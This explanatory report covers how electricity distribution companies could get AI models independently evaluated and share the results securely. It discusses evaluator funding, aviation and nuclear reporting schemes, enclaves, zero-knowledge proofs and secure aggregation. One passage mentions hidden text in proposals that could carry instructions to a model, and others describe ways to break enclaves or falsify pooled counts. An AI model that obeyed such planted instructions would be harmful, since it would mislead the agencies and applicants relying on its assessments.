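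The proposal has no separate tier for other operators of the same model. The company under evaluation and the body that supervises evaluators would get the full report. The vendor would get the findings about its own system, standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous trends, and the public would get a short statement of the result and its limitations. The four companies that most need to know about the broken cloud problem would therefore have to learn of it from the public statement, where the fifth company would least want to disclose it.

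Several US states have started to legislate. California will designate IVOs by 2028 but does not require anyone to hire one. Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five IVOs. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which might appeal to a utility that fears lawsuits. As Kalkar and colleagues summarise them, none of these laws would require a utility to have its voltage model evaluated. They argue that the emphasis on frontier developers neglects the organisations that use AI. The gap they describe is real, although they work for organisations active in AI evaluation and so have an interest in a broad mandate.

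### How much access an outside tester needs

Vendors worry that a tester with access to a model might leak it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines this risk for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a UK defence think tank. The paper draws on three workshops and 39 experts, and distinguishes three levels of access. The table applies these levels to the voltage model.

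| Level | What the tester gets | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The model's outputs and basic documentation | Run 600 scenarios and count the failures |
| Grey box | Some internal values and fuller documentation | Find near misses, where the model almost chose a different command |
| White box | The weights, training data and full development records | Check whether the training data included broken cloud |

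Each higher level of access allows a better evaluation but exposes more to theft. The risks include theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords, and testers who keep their access after the work ends. RUSI's remedies follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people the least access they need and ending it on a fixed date.

The paper covers only closed frontier models, whose developers keep the weights private. It excludes models with niche uses, such as the voltage model, and it excludes testing by regulators. Google supported the project, and the framework mostly protects the developer's secrets. In infrastructure, the tester also needs the operator's network data, which may be more useful to an attacker than the model. The same security principles would suit that data, but someone would have to work out the details. Black-box access is enough to measure a failure rate, so the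 distribution companies could learn a lot without asking for the weights.

### When companies pay their own evaluators

An evaluator that depends on the vendor for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating.

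One proposal would require companies to pay into a fund run by an independent administrator. The administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages, regardless of their findings. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but could not choose its own. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they test.

There is good evidence for this approach from outside AI. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution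 limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so the payments alone may not explain the improvement. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than an AI evaluation. But the five distribution companies could try something similar without waiting for a law, by paying into a joint account and letting a university or regulator choose the evaluator.

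### The UK roadmap and the shortage of assessors

A fund is useful only if there are competent evaluators to hire. The UK government has tried to increase their supply since September 2025, when its technology department, DSIT, published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. In it, DSIT promised a consortium to professionalise the market, a skills framework, a map of the information assessors need, and an innovation fund.

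The map is most relevant to evidence that companies keep private. techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025) explains that some firms withhold information because they do not know what an assessor needs and fear giving away too much. An agreed list of what assessors need would help, but it would not persuade a vendor to disclose a bad result.

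Progress has been steady but slow. The consortium launched in June 2026 under BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory has opened a Centre for AI Measurement. By September, the consortium was still working on the map, the skills framework and a code of ethics, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The innovation fund was just opening for applications at that point.

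More than 12,000 people work in AI assurance in the UK, but the field has no agreed competency framework or professional body, so it is hard to tell how many of them could assess a voltage controller. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how a company manages AI, so a company could meet it and still have a model that fails under patchy cloud.

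The shortage of qualified evaluators could be severe. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities. If one in ten wanted an evaluation each year, and each took a team six weeks, the work would occupy about 40 teams full-time. Every team would need people who understood both machine learning and power networks. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting specialists form consortia and licensing each IVO only for particular kinds of work. They also suggest proficiency tests, some hidden among an evaluator's ordinary cases. These measures would improve the quality of evaluations but would not add many power engineers.

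A clearing house needs fewer experts, because companies do their own testing and the clearing house's staff only read the results.

### ASRS and ASIAS

Aviation has had a clearing house for 50 years. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

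The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Reporters write their name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and remove identifying details from the report.

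The strip is also valuable to the pilot. The FAA will generally not fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days and have no violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

ASRS collects only reports of problems, so it cannot show how common they are. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA began in 2007, can show this because airlines also contribute recorder data from ordinary flights. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data. An airline can compare its rate of events such as badly aligned landings with the pooled rate, but it cannot see another airline's rate. The FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish airlines.

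ASIAS is the better model for AI test results because the five companies need to pool clean trials as well as failures, and they worry mainly about consequences for themselves rather than for individual employees.

### INPO

The nuclear industry created a peer body after a similar failure to share a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send its other customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

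US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watches people work and grades the plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn how their companies compare at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades, so a poor one can cost a company money.

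The three schemes differ in who can see what:

| | ASRS | ASIAS | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff | Airlines | Nuclear plant operators |
| Who sees identified evidence | NASA's analysts, until they return the strip | MITRE | INPO's staff and visiting engineers |
| What the regulator sees | Reports without names | Pooled trends | Plant evaluations, but it does not keep copies |
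| What the public sees | A database of reports without names | Occasional summaries | Almost nothing |
| Main protection | A limited waiver of penalties | A ban on use for enforcement | Confidentiality agreements |

INPO's confidentiality has survived a legal challenge. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the nuclear regulator did not have to release INPO reports it had received voluntarily.

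### Whether these schemes improve safety

Safety improved in both industries after the schemes began, but it is hard to tell how much the schemes contributed. US regulators also responded to the TWA crash by requiring airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. These devices alone probably prevented many similar crashes.

A joint team from the FAA and industry credits its work with an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS did not start until the end of that period, so it can explain little of that fall. Fatal airline accidents then remained very rare for more than 15 years, which is encouraging, but there were too few to measure any further improvement.

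Collecting data also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing flight data and found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

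In 1980, a typical US reactor shut down automatically about seven times per 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a year's running). By 2000 it did so less than once. It is unclear how much INPO contributed to this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also imposed stricter rules after Three Mile Island, and companies lose a lot of money when a reactor stops. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion in the preceding years.

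The accidents that led to these schemes may be the best evidence for sharing. In both cases, somebody already had the information that might have prevented the disaster. The fifth company is in the same position as United in 1974, although the stakes are much lower.

### Private grades and public accountability

Residents near a nuclear plant cannot find out its INPO grade. An industry that inspects itself in private could protect a bad member, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. INPO's defenders reply that secrecy makes people candid, and that companies have a strong reason to be tough on one another because an accident at one plant could shut down every plant. Joseph Rees made this argument in his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

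Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania support both sides. INPO criticised the plant privately for years, but its problems persisted. In 1987, the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner, whose chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once a public regulator had intervened.

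The NRC also has its own inspectors at every plant and publishes most of their safety findings, so the public does not depend on INPO. No comparable regulator inspects AI in electricity distribution. A peer body for the five companies would therefore be harder to hold accountable. Its members would also have less reason to be strict, since high voltage on one network does not threaten the others' business.

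Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, independent of the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute (API), but the industry set up its new safety centre inside the API.

Borrowing engineers is still a good idea because it eases the shortage of assessors. An engineer who has run the voltage model for two years at one company needs little training to examine it at another. To make the process more accountable, the companies could publish the date of each visit, the questions the visitors examined and whether the company they visited had fixed the problems they found. The regulator could read the full report.

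### A common tool for Europe's electricity companies

European electricity companies have recently examined how to build a clearing house for cybersecurity. EU rules required ENTSO-E, which represents high-voltage grid operators, to study a common sharing tool jointly with the EU DSO Entity, which represents distribution companies. Their *Feasibility Study on Common Tool* (June 2026) considers a new tool and three existing ones.

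A new tool would be feasible but expensive. The study does not estimate its price, but for comparison it cites an EU platform for reporting product vulnerabilities, at more than €10 million over four years, and a planned "single-entry point" for several kinds of report, at €8 million over five years. A separate tool would also make companies report the same event twice.

No existing tool meets all the requirements. National authorities use CIRAS to exchange incident summaries, but companies have no access to it. The vulnerability platform would meet most of the requirements but, as designed, cannot anonymise reports. MISP works well for sharing threat information voluntarily but is not meant for reporting to authorities. ENTSO-E and EU DSO Entity recommend waiting for the single-entry point, which was still a proposal. In the meantime, they recommend using encrypted email or existing national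 channels.

Buckley reaches a similar conclusion about AI in the UK. She recommends that government build AI into existing incident-reporting systems instead of creating new ones, and that it map where infrastructure companies use AI and who is responsible for it. The map would show the distribution companies' regulator which of them use the same model. She also recommends that regulators publish shared expectations for AI assurance, so that a vendor selling to both water and electricity companies does not have to prepare different evidence for each.

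### What would have to change for AI evaluation results

The European tool would need considerable changes before the five companies could use it for test results:

| | Planned cybersecurity tool | AI evaluation results |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a report | An attack, a threat or an undisclosed vulnerability | Any completed test, including a clean one |
| What it contains | The cause, severity and affected products | Trials and failures by scenario type, with the exact model version and settings |
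| Identity | Authorities remove it before passing the report on | A permanent code name for each company, so that nobody counts a test twice |
| Who receives it | Authorities, and companies that the event might affect | Also the vendor, and buyers who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Permission | An authority approves sharing between companies | Companies agree in advance to share pooled totals |

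Anonymity is much harder with five contributors than with thousands of pilots. A report that mentions broken cloud and a network with a lot of solar power may identify the company involved to anyone in the industry. Removing those details would protect the company, but the other contributors need them. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026), which reports findings from discussions about AI in energy, generalised its examples so that readers could not link them to any organisation, site or system. That works for lessons about governance, but an engineer could not use a similarly general warning to decide when to switch off a model.

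Totals can also reveal individual results. Suppose the clearing house reports three failures in 3,000 trials. A sixth company then joins, and the next report gives five failures in 3,600. Anyone can subtract and learn that the newcomer had two failures in 600. The clearing house could avoid this by updating the total only after several companies have joined, though it should send urgent warnings immediately.

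The legal status of a report also matters. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes voluntary sharing, which helps everyone learn, from mandatory reports to an authority, and advises against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If telling the clearing house about three simulated failures triggered a legal deadline, the fifth company would consult its lawyers first and might share nothing.

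In North America, the E-ISAC could hold AI test results. NERC runs this information-sharing centre for electricity companies and keeps it separate from its enforcement staff. Expanding the centre's role would probably be cheaper than creating a new body, but its experts specialise in security, so it would need to hire people who understand model testing.

Pendleton and colleagues want companies and governments to adopt resilience measures before AI becomes too deeply embedded to change cheaply. They compare AI to the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with its security problems ever since. The argument also supports setting up sharing arrangements early, since a distribution company has the most leverage over contract terms before it buys.

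### A single store of everyone's weaknesses

A clearing house that held every company's failure conditions and network data would be a tempting target for hackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into a similar collection, a CISA system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments from US chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that any data had been stolen, but it had to warn the companies that theirs might have been.

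Good security and collecting less data both reduce this risk. CIRAS does not encrypt its stored data because the data are not sensitive. The distribution companies' clearing house could similarly hold only the model version and the number of trials and failures for each type of scenario. A thief would still learn that broken cloud was a weakness, but would get no network diagrams or sensor readings.

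The companies could also keep the detailed data on their own computers. In the 2000s, NASA built a prototype for pooling flight data that left each airline's records on a server at the airline. Analysts queried the servers and combined the results. The five companies could answer the clearing house's queries about their logs in the same way, though someone would still have to check the answers.

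## Proving evaluation results without revealing them

If the five companies keep their detailed data on their own computers and send the clearing house only answers, someone still has to check the answers. A company can run its test inside a sealed part of a processor that signs the result, or attach a mathematical proof to the result. The companies can also combine their failure counts so that they reveal only the total.

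### Running the test in a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area of a processor. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read the data inside. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed hash is called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with the hash of software they have inspected.

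Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model when its owner and the tester do not trust each other. For the vendor and the fifth company, the protocol would work like this:

1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect, creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation that includes the key.
2. The vendor and the company check the attestation. The vendor encrypts its model so that only the enclave can open it, and the company does the same with its 600 scenarios and the program that scores them.
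3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the scenarios and produces a single result, "3 failures in 600".
4. The chip signs a second attestation, which ties this result to the hashes of the model, the scenarios and the scoring program. The enclave publishes it in a public log like those for web certificates.

The protocol hides the company's network from the vendor and the model's weights from the company. The sixth company learns only the result, which it can read in the log, and the hashes. If the installed model also runs in an enclave, each later output comes with an attestation that it came from the model that got that score.

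The signature does not show that the scoring program works correctly. A program that always printed "0 failures" would get a valid attestation, so somebody has to read it. In the protocol, the auditor and a regulator agree on the program and the test data beforehand. The vendor also has reason to read the program, because a malicious one could leak parts of the model in its output. A count between 0 and 600 can leak very little, since it carries only about nine bits of information.

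The company might also run the test several times and publish only the best result. Recording the attestation from the first step in the same public log would help reveal this, because an abandoned run would leave an entry with no result.

### What an enclave costs, and who might break it

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (weights). They compressed the model to fit into the enclave's memory and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising text and responding to provocative messages. The table compares the enclave with the same number of processor cores outside an enclave, and with a graphics processor (GPU) running the uncompressed model. Tokens are the pieces of words that the model reads and writes.

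| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By these figures, using the enclave costs about 48 times as much as using the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times, but that matches the figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect a version that uses GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

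Most of the extra cost comes from running a large language model without a GPU. A small voltage model might run on an ordinary processor anyway, in which case the first two columns are the more relevant comparison. The enclave was about 10% slower and needed a machine that cost $0.38 an hour instead of $0.19. Ten hours of testing there would cost $3.80.

In an optional step of the protocol, an enclave compresses the model and attests that the small copy came from the full one. The vendor could then have the small copy tested and sell the full one. In the table, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower, although other settings also differed, so a distribution company should test the version it will install.

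Everyone who relies on the result must trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was also the cloud host. Running the test on several makers' chips would let each reader choose which attestation to believe. It would also give attackers more chances to steal the model and the scenarios, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak both.

Enclaves can be broken by someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to tap the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems and could forge attestations. The distribution company therefore should not host the test in its own server room if it wants outsiders to believe the result. A machine at a cloud company or a university would be more convincing, but encrypted network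 data would then have to leave the distribution company.

AI companies are developing similar systems to protect customer data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for showing that only servers proven trustworthy can read certain encrypted data.

### Checking one past decision

An enclave can also produce evidence about a particular decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for an agency that uses a language model to help assess research proposals. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret because applicants could otherwise tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency applied the approved rules to the proposal as submitted.

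Before any proposals arrive, the agency signs and publishes a list of hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software. For each proposal, the system records the hash of the original file and makes a copy without hidden text, which might contain instructions to the model. The model assesses this copy inside an enclave, which signs a record of the hashes, the time and the assessment. An auditor can use this record to make five checks. A similar record would be useful for the second distribution company's decision at 14:07, when the model connected a capacitor bank and the voltage rose too high.

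| What the auditor checks | Equivalent for the 14:07 decision |
|---|---|
| The signature comes from a genuine enclave | The same |
| The enclave loaded the approved model, rules and prompt | It loaded version 4.2 with the approved settings |
| Nobody changed the assessment afterwards | The model's output was "connect bank 7" |
| The file is the one the applicant submitted | The readings are the ones the sensors sent |
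| A trusted service stamped the time before any dispute | The record dates from 14:07 |

The fourth check is much weaker for voltage control. An applicant has a copy of the proposal and would notice if the agency had changed it. Nobody outside the distribution company has a copy of its sensor readings, so the company could alter them before they reached the enclave.

According to Bicakci, attestation shows only that the approved system produced an assessment from the recorded input, not whether the assessment is fair or scientifically correct. Passing all five checks would therefore not show that connecting the bank was the right decision. The agency would have a conflict of interest if it kept the list of approved versions, so Bicakci suggests giving that job to a regulator or another independent body. The paper presents a design but no prototype, and a voltage controller would need timing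 tests before anyone put an enclave between its sensors and its switches.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be "a model whose weights have this hash gives this output for this input". Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, rate the overhead of these proofs as moderate to high and that of hardware enclaves as low. But proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions, so whoever checks one does not have to trust a hardware maker.

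To make a proof, the vendor's computer breaks the model's calculation into a series of additions and multiplications and records every intermediate value. It then encodes this record as a polynomial, a formula such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1. If any step is wrong, the polynomial differs from the one a correct calculation would give. Two different polynomials of degree *d* (the highest power of *x*) agree at no more than *d* points, so a check at a randomly chosen point will almost certainly expose the error.

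The chance of missing an error falls as the number of possible points grows. With a degree of one million and 2.1 billion possible points, a false record would pass about one time in 2,100, which is far too often. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses about 2.1 billion numbers for a model's arithmetic but draws the random points from a set of about 2^124. A false record of degree one million would then pass about once in 2 × 10^31 attempts. The computer derives the "random" points from a hash of the proof so far, so the vendor cannot pick convenient ones and anyone can check the proof later.

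Values at random points still reveal a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system masks the values with additional random numbers. Solberg's system does not yet include this step, so it is meant for models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 such proofs.

### Proving a score with secret weights

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to test scores. It uses zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that a reader can check without contacting the prover. The vendor converts its model into a form suitable for proofs, runs it on a public set of test questions, and makes a proof for each answer. Each proof contains the same hash of the model's weights, so readers can check that one model gave all the answers. They can also compare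 the answers with the correct ones.

If the vendor published every answer, a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. The vendor can instead make one more proof that all the other proofs are valid and that the answers add up to the claimed score. Readers then see only the score. This takes more computing, and somebody has to check that the scoring is right.

A customer can later challenge the vendor to prove that a particular output came from a model with the same hash. The proof does not have to be ready when the model acts. The voltage model could switch a capacitor bank immediately, and the vendor could generate the proof that evening or only if someone disputed the decision.

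South and colleagues took 0.3 seconds to prove one output of a neural network with 3,600 parameters, and 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with 19,800. The proof for a small language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes to produce and under three seconds to check.

A specialised control model could be at the small end of this range. If each of the 600 scenarios lasts an hour and the voltage model makes a decision every 30 seconds, the test contains 72,000 decisions. The proofs would take six hours at 0.3 seconds each, or about two and a half days at 3.1 seconds each. Even the 2024 method would be fast enough for a test that a company runs once per version.

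Voltage control adds a complication because each command changes the voltages that the model reads next. South and colleagues fixed their questions in advance, but a proof about the voltage model would also have to cover the simulator that computes those voltages. For the simulator, it would be enough to prove that the voltages at each step satisfy the power-flow equations, which is easier than repeating the search for a solution.

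A reader must trust the cryptography and the software that translated the model. South and colleagues' system also depends on a one-time setup that uses secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so several organisations normally generate them together, and only one of them needs to destroy its part to prevent forgery.

### When the test data are secret too

In South and colleagues' main design, anyone can read the test questions, but the fifth company doesn't want to publish its scenarios because they contain a model of its network. The method can also hide the test data, though South and colleagues warn that a score on an unknown test means little by itself. For example, a system could score 597 out of 600 on a test made up of 600 versions of the same mild evening.

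They suggest publishing a hash of the secret test data and proving facts about the data separately. The fifth company could prove that at least 50 of its scenarios include solar output falling by more than half within five minutes, without revealing any of them. This works for properties that someone can define in numbers. For other properties, an inspector could read the scenarios in confidence and sign the hash, and the proof would show that the company used the same file.

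A more awkward problem is that the computer making the proof normally needs both the weights and the scenarios, but the vendor has the weights and the company has the scenarios. One of them would have to give its secret to the other or to a third party. An enclave handles this better because both can send it encrypted data. The cryptographic alternative is multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them having access to all the inputs, but it is very slow for large models.

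### How large a model can be proved

Researchers can now produce proofs for much larger models than they could in 2024. Using a single server, *ZKTorch* (2025) proved the outputs of every model in a standard industry benchmark for small devices, with little loss of accuracy. The benchmark included models for recognising objects and analysing medical scans, which are probably closer than a chatbot to what an infrastructure company would use.

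The largest results are for language models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a system that lets a provider prove which model produced a response. The table uses Solberg's figures for the last three systems, including an earlier system, zkLLM.

| System | Model's parameters | Time to make a proof | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
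| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one output | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for one inference | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The systems used different hardware and did not all prove the same thing. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a response, while Sable checks all of them. FlashProve's model also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Still, the model is about 1.6 million times the size of South and colleagues' language model.

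Proving a model's output still takes much more computation than running the model. In tests reported in *zkComposer* (2026), an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model had generated in less than a tenth of a second, about 1,600 times as long. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Solberg gives an overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That could be too much to pay for every message to a popular chatbot, but a utility could easily afford it for an annual test.

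*Beyond Training* (2026), a September review, found that none of the four AI vendors it examined sold such proofs, and concluded that the method still needed research and development. FlashProve, which appeared two months later, is only a prototype, but it shows that size is no longer the main obstacle.

FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs about a copy of the model that calculates in whole numbers. AI companies normally run models with floating-point numbers, whose results can change slightly with the hardware and the order of the operations. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the proof therefore covers a model the customer is not using. Solberg's whole-number copy of one model, for example, chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. A distribution company could avoid the problem by testing and installing the whole-number version.

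Methods that need less computation check only a sample of the calculation. Song's version works with the floating-point model, but at its default settings a provider could get almost half of the calculation wrong and still pass. This is enough to catch a provider that has secretly substituted a smaller model, since nearly all of the calculation would then be wrong. It is less suitable for a switching decision, where one wrong step could matter. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a sampling method that makes a proof in milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. But each of its proofs reveals some of the weights.

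### Adding up five secret counts

Secure aggregation lets several parties calculate a total without showing anyone the numbers behind it. It is a simple form of multi-party computation, which Bicakci suggests for combining scores from models that run in enclaves. The five companies could use it to add up their failure counts, since the total supports a much tighter bound than any one company's count.

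Suppose the companies draw the letters A to E at random, and the fifth company draws C. Their failure counts, from A to E, are 0, 0, 3, 0 and 0. Each company splits its count into five shares, each between 0 and 9,999. It picks four at random and chooses the fifth so that the last four digits of the sum equal its count. C's shares, for example, add up to 30,003. Each company keeps one share and sends one to each of the others over an encrypted connection.

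| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Share for D | Share for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A (0 failures) | 4,127 | 8,350 | 2,918 | 6,604 | 8,001 |
| From B (0 failures) | 7,262 | 519 | 3,846 | 9,075 | 9,298 |
| From C (3 failures) | 1,530 | 6,481 | 9,707 | 5,264 | 7,021 |
| From D (0 failures) | 8,893 | 3,172 | 456 | 7,738 | 9,741 |
| From E (0 failures) | 2,049 | 5,916 | 6,383 | 1,127 | 4,525 |
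| Last four digits of the column's sum | 3,861 | 4,438 | 3,310 | 9,808 | 8,586 |

Each company adds up the column of shares it holds and publishes the last four digits of the sum. The five published numbers add up to 30,003, whose last four digits are 0003, so the companies had three failures in total.

A single share reveals nothing about a company's failures. B received 6,481 from C, and would have been just as likely to receive that number if C had had no failures or 600. But the total is three and C had three failures itself, so C learns that the other four companies had none.

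The companies could repeat the calculation for each type of scenario. If each of the five ran 50 broken-cloud scenarios, the total would be three failures in 250, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3%. All five would then know to be careful on cloudy afternoons, but not that all three failures occurred on one network, whose own 50 scenarios give an upper bound of about 15%.

Employers in the Boston area have used a related method since 2015 to study pay gaps without showing one another their payrolls. Their totals, like the distribution companies', are only as accurate as the figures each participant enters.

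### Collusion and false counts

If A, B and D share their counts with each other, they can work out that C and E had three failures between them, but not how many each had. If E joins in, all four know that C had all three. No method that publishes the total can prevent this, because they only have to subtract their own counts from it.

False counts are a more serious weakness. If C enters 0, the total is 0 and the companies will wrongly conclude from 3,000 clean trials that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A company can also cancel another's failures. If E enters 9,997, the counts add up to 10,000, which the companies will read as zero.

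A zero-knowledge proof that each count lies between 0 and 600 would stop E. Stopping C is harder, because 0 is a plausible count. One solution would be to run each company's test in an enclave that splits the count into shares before anything leaves it, so that C has no chance to change it.

Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025), in *ZKP-FedEval*, avoid sharing counts. Each participant proves that a model's error on its own data is below a threshold, without revealing the error itself. They tried this with small models that recognise handwritten digits and human movements. A threshold gives less information than a count. If each distribution company proved only that it had at most five failures in 600, there could be up to 25 in total. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 1.2%, instead of the 0.26% calculated from the true total.

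### From the tested model to the one in use

Even a valid proof about version 4.2 of a model is no evidence about version 4.3, so after every update someone has to compare the hashes in the proof with those of the installed model and its settings.

Parts of the system may run outside the enclave. If the solar forecast comes from another company's server, the enclave can attest to the forecasts it received but not to how the server produced them. The forecasting company could change its model without affecting any hash that the distribution company checks.

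Enclaves that can hold a whole AI system also need fairly recent server processors, but control equipment often stays in service for 15 years or more, and small controllers may not support enclaves at all. This matters little for tests, because they can run in the cloud. For live decisions, the company could run the model on a new server connected to the old controllers. The attestation would then cover only the command that left the server, so the company would need other evidence that the switch moved.

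None of these methods can tell the sixth company whether the fifth company's scenarios resemble conditions on its own network.

### OpenMined's case for infrastructure

OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes privacy-enhancing technologies, argues in *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* that infrastructure operators should adopt these technologies, which include the methods described here, before a major incident forces them to. The paper points out that operators often buy AI models with little information about them, and that security depends on sharing data between operators, suppliers and regulators. Encrypted controls could let outsiders examine or stress-test a model without getting unrestricted access to everything else.

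Schnabl and colleagues showed in experiments that a tester can score a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, and the price would be reasonable for a small model.

OpenMined also says the technologies reduce unintended outputs, from hallucinations to "catastrophic system failures", but it gives no measurements. An enclave would run the voltage model unchanged, so the model would make the same mistake on a cloudy afternoon. The technologies could reduce failures indirectly, by making companies more willing to share what went wrong, which is a good reason to use them but a more modest one than OpenMined offers.

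It also states that current tools can manage data controls at scale, but it does not name an infrastructure operator that has used them. None of the experiments above took place at one. The closest precedent may be a 2013 smart-metering prototype that used secret shares to process customers' readings without exposing any household's.

OpenMined lists nonstandard hardware and a shortage of skilled people among the obstacles to securing AI in infrastructure, and notes that some water authorities consist of one person. Such an authority is unlikely to set up an enclave or commission a zero-knowledge proof. Secure aggregation is much easier to use because it needs no special hardware, and five companies can do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.
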